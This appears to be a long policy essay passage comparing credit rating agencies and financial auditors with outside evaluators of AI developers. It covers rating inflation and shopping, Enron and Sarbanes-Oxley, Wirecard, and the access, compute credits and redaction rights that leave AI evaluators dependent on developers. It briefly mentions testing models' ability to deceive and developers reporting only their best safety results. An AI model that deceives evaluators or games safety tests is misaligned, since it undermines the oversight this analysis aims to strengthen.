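Car buyers have a personal reason to care about a car's safety rating, since they will be sitting in the car. For years Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection separately, and manufacturers were much slower to improve it than occupant protection. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, so a car could no longer earn five stars without it. The most severe risks from AI also fall mainly on people other than the customer, and a separate rating for those risks would probably affect sales as little as the pedestrian stars did.

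## Credit ratings: what happens when the rated company chooses and pays the rater

A borrower usually chooses the credit rating agency that assesses it and pays the agency's fee. This subject-pays model is called issuer-pays in finance, because the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Rating agencies still look more independent than a safety team inside an AI developer, because they are separate companies from the borrowers they assess.

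A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. AAA is the highest rating, and anything below BBB counts as speculative. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate the business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, estimated in its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) that the three had produced about 94% of outstanding ratings in structured finance, which turns pools of loans into bonds.

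### Why borrowers began to pay

John Moody started rating railway bonds in 1909, and for about sixty years investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

One common explanation is that subscribers could easily share what they had paid for. A rating is only a few letters long, and photocopiers had made the analysis behind it easy to copy too. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, conclude from a theoretical model that investor-pays is efficient if raters can stop this free-riding, but otherwise produces too little information. An advantage of issuer-pays is that everyone can see the rating for free.

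Regulation is the other explanation for the switch to issuer-pays. Since 1936, US regulators had barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC created an official category of raters whose grades would count in its rules. An issuer that wanted to sell to regulated investors needed a good grade from one of these raters, and would pay for it. The 1975 decision came too late to have caused the switch, but it probably helped entrench it. Seven firms initially had the designation, mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no new ones until 2003.

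### Inflation and shopping

The issuer-pays model can distort ratings in two ways. In rating inflation, a rater gives a higher grade than it believes is accurate in order to win or keep business. In rating shopping, the issuer asks several raters for an opinion and publishes only the most favorable one, which can distort ratings even if every rater is honest.

Suppose a bond's true expected loss is 10%. Honest raters estimate it independently, and each is equally likely to arrive at 8% or 12%. A single rater is right on average. An issuer that asks two raters and publishes the lower estimate has to publish 12% only if both arrive at 12%, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published estimate is therefore:

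(3/4 × 8%) + (1/4 × 12%) = 9%

With three raters, all of them arrive at 12% only one time in eight:

(7/8 × 8%) + (1/8 × 12%) = 8.5%

On a $100 million bond, the published figure understates the expected loss by $1.5 million, even though no rater lied. A developer that reports only the best of five safety test results benefits in the same way, by understating its product's risk.

The issuer's gain from shopping depends on how much the raters disagree. If they had estimated 9.8% or 10.2%, the best of three would average 9.85%, and shopping would hardly be worth the trouble. In a 2009 theory by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, raters report honestly but disagree more about products that are harder to rate, so issuers of those products gain more from picking the best rating. The theory also assumes that investors don't correct for this selection. An investor who knew that the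 issuer had asked three raters could add 1.5 percentage points to the published figure. But nobody told investors which raters had looked at a deal and not been hired, as the president of Moody's ratings business acknowledged in 2008.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds dishonest raters to the theory. In its model, a rater sets a fee, studies the investment and privately forms a view that is right more often than not. The rater then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays the fee only if it decides to publish the rating. Some investors understand the rater's incentives, and others take ratings at face value. A rater that gives a bad investment a good rating earns the fee but loses future business if the investment defaults.

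Suppose a rater earns a $1 million fee only if it gives a bond a high grade, and loses $10 million in business if that bond defaults. If a bad bond has a 15% chance of default, a high grade costs the rater $1.5 million on average, which is more than the fee, so the rater does better by grading honestly. In a boom, the chance of default may fall to 5%. The expected cost then drops to $0.5 million, and inflating the grade becomes profitable.

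Bolton and colleagues also find that competition can make ratings worse. Across a broad range of conditions in their model, two raters serve the market less well than one because, although the second gives investors more information, it also lets the issuer shop for the more favorable rating. Raters are more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring them large or repeated business. The main version of the model assumes a fixed penalty for raters caught inflating, but the result about competition also holds in an extension where investors decide how much to trust a rater after seeing how its ratings turned out.

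### When S&P changed who paid

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created something close to an experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout that period, so its grades served as a benchmark. An improving economy, for example, should have raised Moody's grades as well as S&P's.

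S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, but rose to match them after it began charging issuers. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This cut the typical issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only in bonds where S&P had more to gain from leniency, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

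*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default after the switch, relative to agencies that still charged investors. S&P's higher grades may therefore have been better informed, perhaps because companies that paid for a rating also told the rater more about their business.

The two findings are compatible. Private information is probably most useful for rating risky companies, so the larger increase among weak issuers could reflect either better information or a conflict of interest. The link with fees looks more like a conflict of interest, although big issuers that pay high fees may also share more information. The effect was modest, and S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's but did not exceed them.

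### The mortgage years

Things went much worse with collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank collects a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on it in slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn an AAA rating even if the pool is full of risky loans. Banks wanted the largest possible AAA tranche. They had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they usually knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.

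Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009) uses data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, it compares the share that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The agency departed from its model in the issuer's favour 84% of the time, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

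The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, 42.6% of the deal qualified for AAA, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. In the best fifth it added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang checked whether experienced managers, insurance or other protections could justify the adjustments, and found they could not. The agency later downgraded the deals with large adjustments more than the others. If analysts had been adding valid information that the model lacked, those deals should have held up at least as well.

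Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA tranches from before April 2007 met the agency's published standard for default risk. They estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its standard, a difference worth about $86 billion across the sample.

None of this shows what the analysts were thinking. SEC examiners reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Unconscious bias would not show up in emails, but S&P's president cited the examination as evidence that the agency had not lowered its standards to please issuers.

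*Did Subjectivity Play a Role* covers one agency, so it can't separate inflation from shopping. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, set out to separate them using data on both Moody's and S&P, with "catering" as their word for inflation under competitive pressure. If issuers were shopping among honest raters, a tranche with two AAA ratings should be safer than a tranche with one, because two honest raters had approved it. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, the tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often, even though investors had paid extra for them.

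Moody's and S&P had also disagreed about risk more than their ratings showed. In 716 deals with detailed records, their estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, yet they nearly always gave the same AAA rating. When Moody's model allowed a 10% larger AAA tranche than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upwards by about 7%. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche, Moody's adjusted upwards by 3.5%. After the crash, each agency tended to downgrade deals further if it had originally judged them riskier than the other agency had.

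Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team for one type of CDO, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he managed to refuse only one deal in that job. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

*The Credit Rating Crisis*, by contrast, reports evidence consistent with shopping. In its sample, tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Griffin and colleagues have the stronger evidence because their data include the later waves of downgrades, and more than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities rated AAA. They add that shopping and catering are hard to separate completely, since raters have a reason to cater only if issuers can shop.

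### When reputation is enough

Before the crisis, respectable evidence suggested that concern for their reputation kept raters honest. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) compared about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with earlier bond prices. A rater protecting its paying clients would delay bad news, so bond prices would already have fallen by the time it announced a downgrade. Covitz and Harrison concluded that reputation mattered much more to the agencies than conflicts of interest did.

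Covitz and Harrison may well have been right about the corporate bonds they studied. Thousands of companies issue such bonds, so a rater loses little by offending one of them. Structured finance had far fewer customers: in one SEC sample, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and 11 arrangers accounted for 92% of the related CDOs. The business was also growing so fast that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. Besides, Covitz and Harrison looked at changes to existing ratings, whereas an issuer bargains hardest over the initial one.

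Reputation therefore seems to work when a rater has many small customers and a long record that others can check. It failed when a few customers paid a lot for ratings of new, complicated products during a boom, roughly as Bolton and colleagues' model would predict.

### What regulators changed

In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three agencies that issuers would pay for a rater's work up front, whether or not they used the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings because the fee no longer depends on the grade. It doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best rating, so Bolton and colleagues also recommend compulsory disclosure of every rating an issuer has asked for. They warn that a rater with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into getting the rating right.

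In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017 to settle a similar case. Neither settlement included a finding that the agency had broken the law.

Federal oversight had also come late. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC power to register and supervise raters, and the SEC adopted its first rules in June 2007, just as the quality of mortgage securities began to collapse. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, led to stricter rules, which the SEC set out in *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014).

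US rules bar people who sell a rating agency's services from taking part in deciding a rating or the method behind it, though small agencies can apply for an exemption. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose debt she rated, the agency must review her ratings for signs of undue influence. Agencies must also maintain internal controls and publish statistics on how their past ratings performed. SEC staff examine the agencies every year.

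Separating sales from analysis stops salespeople from pressuring analysts, but the analysts still know who pays. In the valuation experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents favoured their own side even when their fee was fixed.

Stricter law did not clearly improve ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank and found no gain in accuracy. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. They had probably become more anxious to protect their reputations, since a rating that is too low protects the agency from blame even though it misleads investors.

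Congress also tried to make ratings matter less. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove their reliance on ratings from their regulations, according to CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*. But the Federal Reserve still used the big agencies' ratings to decide which bonds qualified for the corporate bond-buying programme it set up during the Covid-19 pandemic, as the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, noted.

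Returning to a system in which investors pay for ratings would create other conflicts. Investors who own a bond want it rated highly, while those betting against it want a low rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study whose participants skewed their ratings towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that fund managers may even prefer inflated ratings, because these let them take more risk without appearing to.

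### The board that would have assigned raters

In May 2010 the Senate passed a version of Dodd-Frank that would have stopped issuers of structured products from choosing who rated them first. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board would have assigned an agency to produce each product's first rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, but an agency could no longer have won the assignment by promising a good one.

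Congress weakened the plan before the bill became law in July. The final act told the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". If the SEC did set up a system, it had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one.

The SEC's study, published in December 2012, gave several reasons to doubt the board would work. Issuers could still shop for ratings, because they could buy others on top of the assigned one. Some agencies might decline to take part, and even if most joined, the market might work much as before. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared the board with two alternatives. One was to expand an existing programme that gives other agencies the information they need to rate a deal without being hired, and the other was to change how agencies earn money. The SEC recommended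 only a roundtable to discuss all three.

The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never created the board, so nobody knows whether the system would have worked. The provision is still in the U.S. Code under the heading *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*. The SEC's objection about extra ratings is a fair criticism of the Senate's design, but it hardly justifies doing nothing, since investors would at least have had one rating that the issuer did not choose.

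Credit ratings are a case of partial separation. Regulators have imposed internal barriers at the agencies and now watch them more closely, but issuers still choose and pay their raters.

### What AI evaluation has in common with credit ratings

Evaluating AI resembles rating structured finance more than rating corporate bonds. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an outside evaluator that loses one client may lose much of its income. Developers also release new models every few months, and each release is another contract that a strict evaluator could lose.

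Lawmakers have begun to write private assessments of AI developers into law, as regulators did with credit ratings. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which a verifier's certificate helps a company defend itself in court. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) notes that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers, and expects developers to look for the most lenient ones.

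Supporters of the scheme reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil, who favours compulsory insurance instead, answers that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgement, and that governments turned to private verifiers because they lacked this expertise. The history of credit ratings mostly supports Weil. The SEC has licensed and examined raters for years, but there is only weak evidence that this made them more accurate. The same history does show that a regulator without its own rating department can enforce simpler rules, such as keeping salespeople away from analysts.

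Credit ratings are much easier to check than AI evaluations because bonds default often enough to expose a bad rater. Suppose an agency gives 10,000 bonds a grade meant for a 1-in-1,000 chance of default within a year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Anyone who counts the defaults after a year will find about 100 instead of the expected 10.

Now suppose an evaluator approves 50 AI models, judging that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and is wrong by the same factor, so the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability that none causes a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, compared with about 95% if the evaluator had been right. A clean record is likely either way, so the public could learn little from it about whether the evaluator was too generous.

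Investors could check bond ratings against frequent defaults, but this was not enough to protect those who bought mortgage securities. The loans depended on the same housing market, so most looked safe while prices rose and many failed together when prices fell. AI models may also share weaknesses, because developers train them with similar methods. An AI evaluator can build a checkable record on less serious failures, such as users getting around a safeguard, much as a bond rater does on defaults. But a good record on those failures would be weak evidence that the evaluator can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

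## Financial auditing: what independence rules changed

Listed companies hire and pay the accountants who check their books, much as bond issuers hire and pay their raters. But lawmakers have regulated auditors more heavily than raters, especially since the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. They still let companies pay their auditors, but tried to limit the pressures that payment creates.

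### What an auditor certifies

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion. The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* defines an audit as an examination by an independent firm "for the purpose of expressing an opinion on such statements". A clean opinion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the statements contain no error or omission large enough to mislead investors. Auditors check samples, so they don't promise to have found every fraud, and a clean opinion doesn't mean that the company is well run.

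Auditors work to published standards whose terms have "carefully defined technical meanings" (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Following each accounting rule is not always enough. In 1969 a US appeals court held that the critical test was whether the financial statements as a whole fairly presented the company's position.

Auditors report mainly to shareholders, who own the company but don't run it and need someone to check the managers' account of how they used the money. Thousands of scattered shareholders can't easily hire an auditor together, and each would rather let the others pay. So the company pays, with money that ultimately belongs to the shareholders. The weakness of this arrangement is that, in practice, managers long chose the auditor who would check their account.

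In 1933, Congress considered using government auditors. A senator asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, who audited the auditors, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress left the work to private firms.

### Five threats to independence

The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA (2025), sorts the pressures on an auditor into five threats.

| Threat | How it arises | Example |
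|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor has a financial or other stake in the result | The auditor owns shares in the client |
| Self-review | The auditor has to judge its own earlier work | A firm installs a financial system, then reports on how well it works |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | The client's finance chief recently led the audit |
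| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position | The auditor lobbies for a law on the client's behalf |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from being objective | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor over a disagreement |

An accountant who finds a serious threat to their independence must remove the cause, reduce the threat to a level that a reasonable and informed outsider would accept, or turn down the work. Regulators enforce independence rules even when they have no complaint about the audit itself. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes a case in which the UK regulator fined one of the four largest accounting firms and its lead partner for failing to notice that a separate firm, which audited a related company, had broken the independence rules.

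An AI developer's safety staff can face all five threats. They may hold shares in the company and test safeguards they helped design. They work alongside the people who built the model, and their employer promotes the model and can fire them. An accounting firm with those ties to a client would have to decline the audit.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars in dealings off its books, some of them with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

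Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron. The company called the combination "an integrated audit", and most of its directors saw the close relationship as an advantage.

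Andersen's closeness to Enron meant that it was auditing accounting it had advised on. Enron paid it about $1.3 million for advice on four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. Such protection normally comes from somebody else's money, but the Raptors depended on Enron's own shares, so they weakened when those shares fell. In 2001 Andersen decided that the method it had recommended broke accounting rules, and Enron had to cut its reported shareholder equity by $1.2 billion.

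Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, its staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, but they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and thought they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work.

Enron's board had an audit committee that should have protected the auditor from such pressure. The committee did not lack expertise, since its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor. But the members whom Senate staff interviewed had never telephoned Andersen directly and knew nothing about Bass's removal. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever heard an auditor admit to being too close to management, he said no and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

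The fees don't prove that consulting corrupted the audit. The business magazine CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that money had made the firm less vigilant. Enron provided only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. But the partners who ran the account had much more to lose than the firm did. The $25 million audit fee also gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and a ban on consulting would not have removed that reason.

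Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley required

In 2000, the SEC proposed tight limits on consulting for audit clients, then weakened them after accounting firms lobbied against the plan. Congress went much further in July 2002, after the Enron scandal, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (Public Law 107-204).

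The act bans auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, running internal audits and giving legal advice. The ban mainly addresses self-review, since a firm can no longer audit books that it kept. It also reduces self-interest by removing some of the fees an auditor can earn from a client, and it reduces advocacy by keeping auditors out of their clients' legal disputes. Auditors may still sell tax advice and other permitted services if the client's audit committee approves.

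The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over their roles after five consecutive years, to limit their familiarity with the client. But the audit firm can keep the same client indefinitely.

A cooling-off period covers people who move from the auditor to the client. An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or other top financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The rule addresses familiarity between auditors and their former colleagues, and weakens an auditor's incentive to please a possible future employer. But it applies only to the most senior jobs and lasts only a year.

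The rules on audit committees are mainly meant to stop managers from intimidating auditors. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must appoint the auditor, set its pay and settle its disputes with management. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. Enron had been paying Lord Wakeham, a member of its audit committee, $6,000 a month for consulting on top of his director's pay. Another section of the act makes it illegal for managers to coerce or mislead an auditor in order to distort the accounts.

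Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set auditing standards, inspect accounting firms and punish them. Until then, firms had mostly reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. Inspections are relevant to all five threats because an auditor who gives in to any of them risks leaving evidence in the files.

Congress was more careful about who paid the board than about who paid the auditors. Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies, set in proportion to their market value. A company can't choose its inspector or withhold payment. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants, and none may share in an accounting firm's profits.

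### Changing firms and limiting fees

Sarbanes-Oxley required a study of whether companies should have to change their accounting firm every few years, but the United States never adopted such a rule. Since 2016, the European Union has required its listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, according to Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two or more firms do the audit jointly (FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014)).

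Changing audit firms brings in people with no earlier opinion to defend. An auditor who expects a successor to read the files also has a reason to be careful. But a new auditor knows less about the business. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied bankrupt American companies and found that auditors were more likely to have missed the danger of bankruptcy in their early years with a client.

Italy required companies to change auditors long before the EU did, but the rule did not end the fraud at the food company Parmalat. Parmalat replaced Grant Thornton with Deloitte in 1999, as the law required, while Grant Thornton continued to audit a Cayman Islands subsidiary that claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that did not exist. Parmalat collapsed in 2003.

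The European Union also limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. If a client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for three years in a row, the firm must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the firm can continue the audit for at most two more years. Britain is stricter about listed companies. Extra safeguards start when a listed client regularly provides more than 5% of the firm's fees, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. According to the training site aCOWtancy, the firm must give up the audit if the share is above 10%, and the ceiling for unlisted clients is 15%.

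These limits would not have constrained Andersen, because Enron provided so little of its revenue. They matter most to small firms. A recent extension of the British rules treats companies under the same controlling owner as a single source of fees, and some small firms told the regulator that this would cost them a substantial part of their income, according to Linklaters' *What do the FRC’s revised Ethical Standard and new ORITP Guidance mean*.

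The EU also caps an auditor's fees for permitted consulting at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee had been steady at $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well below the $27 million it paid for consulting.

A company that evaluates AI models would struggle to meet the 15% limit. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there are barely that many frontier developers.

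### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Researchers often test auditors' independence by studying going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings because they can scare off lenders and customers. If consulting fees make auditors lenient, struggling companies that pay their auditors more for consulting should get fewer warnings.

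DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit service fees and impaired independence, and none for audit fees or total fees either. They suggest that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they value the extra fees. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* reports a similar result for 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, after Sarbanes-Oxley had banned the most worrying non-audit services.

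Other studies do find a link. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors gave fewer warnings to struggling clients that paid them more for other services. The auditors could have been lenient, or they may have given fewer false alarms because they were better informed. Accountants have long argued that consulting teaches an auditor about the client's business.

Results also depend on the measure. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of earnings manipulation at companies that paid their auditors more for consulting, though other researchers soon challenged their methods. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies were no more likely to have to correct their accounts later if their auditors had designed their financial systems or done their internal audits, two of the services Congress had banned. Corrections were less common where the auditor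 had sold more tax advice, which Congress still allowed.

I think the evidence is too weak to show that consulting fees usually distort audits, but it doesn't show that the fees are harmless either. A going-concern opinion reflects only the end of an audit, and an auditor could be lenient much earlier, for example by planning fewer checks. Large frauds are also so rare that a study of ordinary companies could easily miss the few cases where fees mattered.

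A more basic limitation is that every auditor in these studies was paid by the company it audited. Comparing clients that paid more with clients that paid less can't reveal a bias that all the auditors shared. To detect such a bias, researchers would have to change who pays, as they did in a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The fee studies therefore don't contradict the experiment in which auditors were more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined it had hired them.

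Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, treat Enron as proof that financial dependence undermines oversight. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose the assessors. They write that auditing research shows financial dependence systematically biases findings. The experiments give some support to this claim, but the studies of real audit fees are much more divided.

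### Public inspections

The evidence for inspections is somewhat better. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom were in countries that refused to let the American board inspect them. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that inspections caused these differences.

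Inspections also seem to have driven out weak firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. These auditors were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor.

Many audits remain poor. The board reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick risky ones. An opinion with too little support can also still be correct.

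An inspection loses much of its value if the firm knows what the inspectors will look at. KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. They used the lists to improve their files for those audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle a case over this conduct and cheating in its internal training exams. Sarbanes-Oxley's cooling-off rule did not cover moves from the board to audit firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board to oversee AI auditors, with cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work.

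### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade, and the EU's rules on fees and banned services had applied for the last few of those years.

Checking a bank balance is one of the most basic steps in an audit. The Financial Times reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balance directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years.

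The Wirecard case is weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because nobody has shown that EY was lenient with the company to keep its fees. It does show that independence rules can't make an auditor sceptical. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts only after journalists had raised detailed suspicions and KPMG, in a special investigation, had failed to verify much of the business.

The head of Germany's audit regulator also had a conflict of interest. He lost his job after he admitted trading Wirecard shares while his office was examining EY's audits of the company. Germany then tightened its rules and ended the option of keeping the same auditor for more than ten years.

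### What the rules left in place

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The audit committee now makes the choice instead of managers, which is an improvement, but the committee spends the company's money and can replace an auditor it finds too difficult.

An audit committee would also protect the public less well at an AI developer. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, whom a financial audit is supposed to protect. A safety audit is supposed to protect everyone the model might harm, and most of them have no vote on the board. Directors who faithfully served the shareholders could still prefer a lenient evaluator.

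The rules also did not increase the number of audit firms. Andersen's collapse left four global firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit nearly every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The EU forbids companies to exclude smaller firms when inviting audit bids, according to the European Parliament, but few small firms could audit a bank with offices in fifty countries.

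Independence rules can narrow a company's choice of auditor even further. Suppose a multinational bank must replace its auditor after ten years. If a second large firm runs its internal audits and a third designs its financial systems, only the fourth can take the job unless the bank ends one of those contracts in time.

With so few firms, regulators also find it hard to punish one severely. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping wealthy Americans evade taxes through illegal shelters. The Justice Department settled with the firm for $456 million instead of prosecuting it. A conviction might have destroyed KPMG, as it had Andersen, and left the world's largest companies with three auditors to choose from.

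## How outside evaluators of AI come to depend on developers

The law requires a listed company to hire an auditor and open its books. Outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety evidence, seldom have comparable rights. They start work when a developer invites them, and they see what the developer agrees to show. Some of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits that take no fee for this work. They therefore avoid the most serious conflict facing auditors and credit raters, which is being paid by the companies they assess, but they depend on developers in other ways.

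### Access, credits and permission to publish

Anyone can pay to test a released model, but an evaluator needs the developer's help to see more than customers do. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Before launching GPT-5, it arranged for outsiders to test the model's ability to hack, plan laboratory work and deceive, among other things.

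Evaluators increasingly want to work inside the companies they assess. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough, partly because the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made the case. It also means that the evaluators able to learn the most will depend most heavily on the company's cooperation.

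Developers also supply computing. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Without free tokens, a study in which GPT-6.2 Astra wrote five billion tokens would cost $200,000 at list price. Charging evaluators for the tokens they use in tests would be perverse, since they would be paying to scrutinize the developer's product. Credits for an evaluator's other research are more of a worry, because the evaluator would have to replace them or cut back that research if its relationship with the developer soured.

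Many agreements also give the developer a redaction right, the power to remove material from an outside evaluator's report before publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A redaction right protects legitimate secrets, but it also allows a developer to remove the details that make a criticism convincing.

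The hope of being invited back may be the hardest pressure to remove, because it affects even an evaluator that wants nothing for itself. Suppose a nonprofit cares only about public safety. It expects to review the same developer four more times, and each review has a 20% chance of uncovering a serious danger that nobody else would find. It has now found a minor fault, and it thinks that publishing the fault would create a 25% chance of never being invited back. On average, publishing would cost:

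0.25 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.2 serious discoveries

The nonprofit does more good by keeping quiet about the minor fault unless it matters at least a fifth as much as a serious danger. The public then gets a more favorable picture than the evaluator has, even though the evaluator's motives are good and no money has changed hands. This can happen without any threat from the developer if the evaluator believes that criticism is risky.

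### Staff, shares and donors

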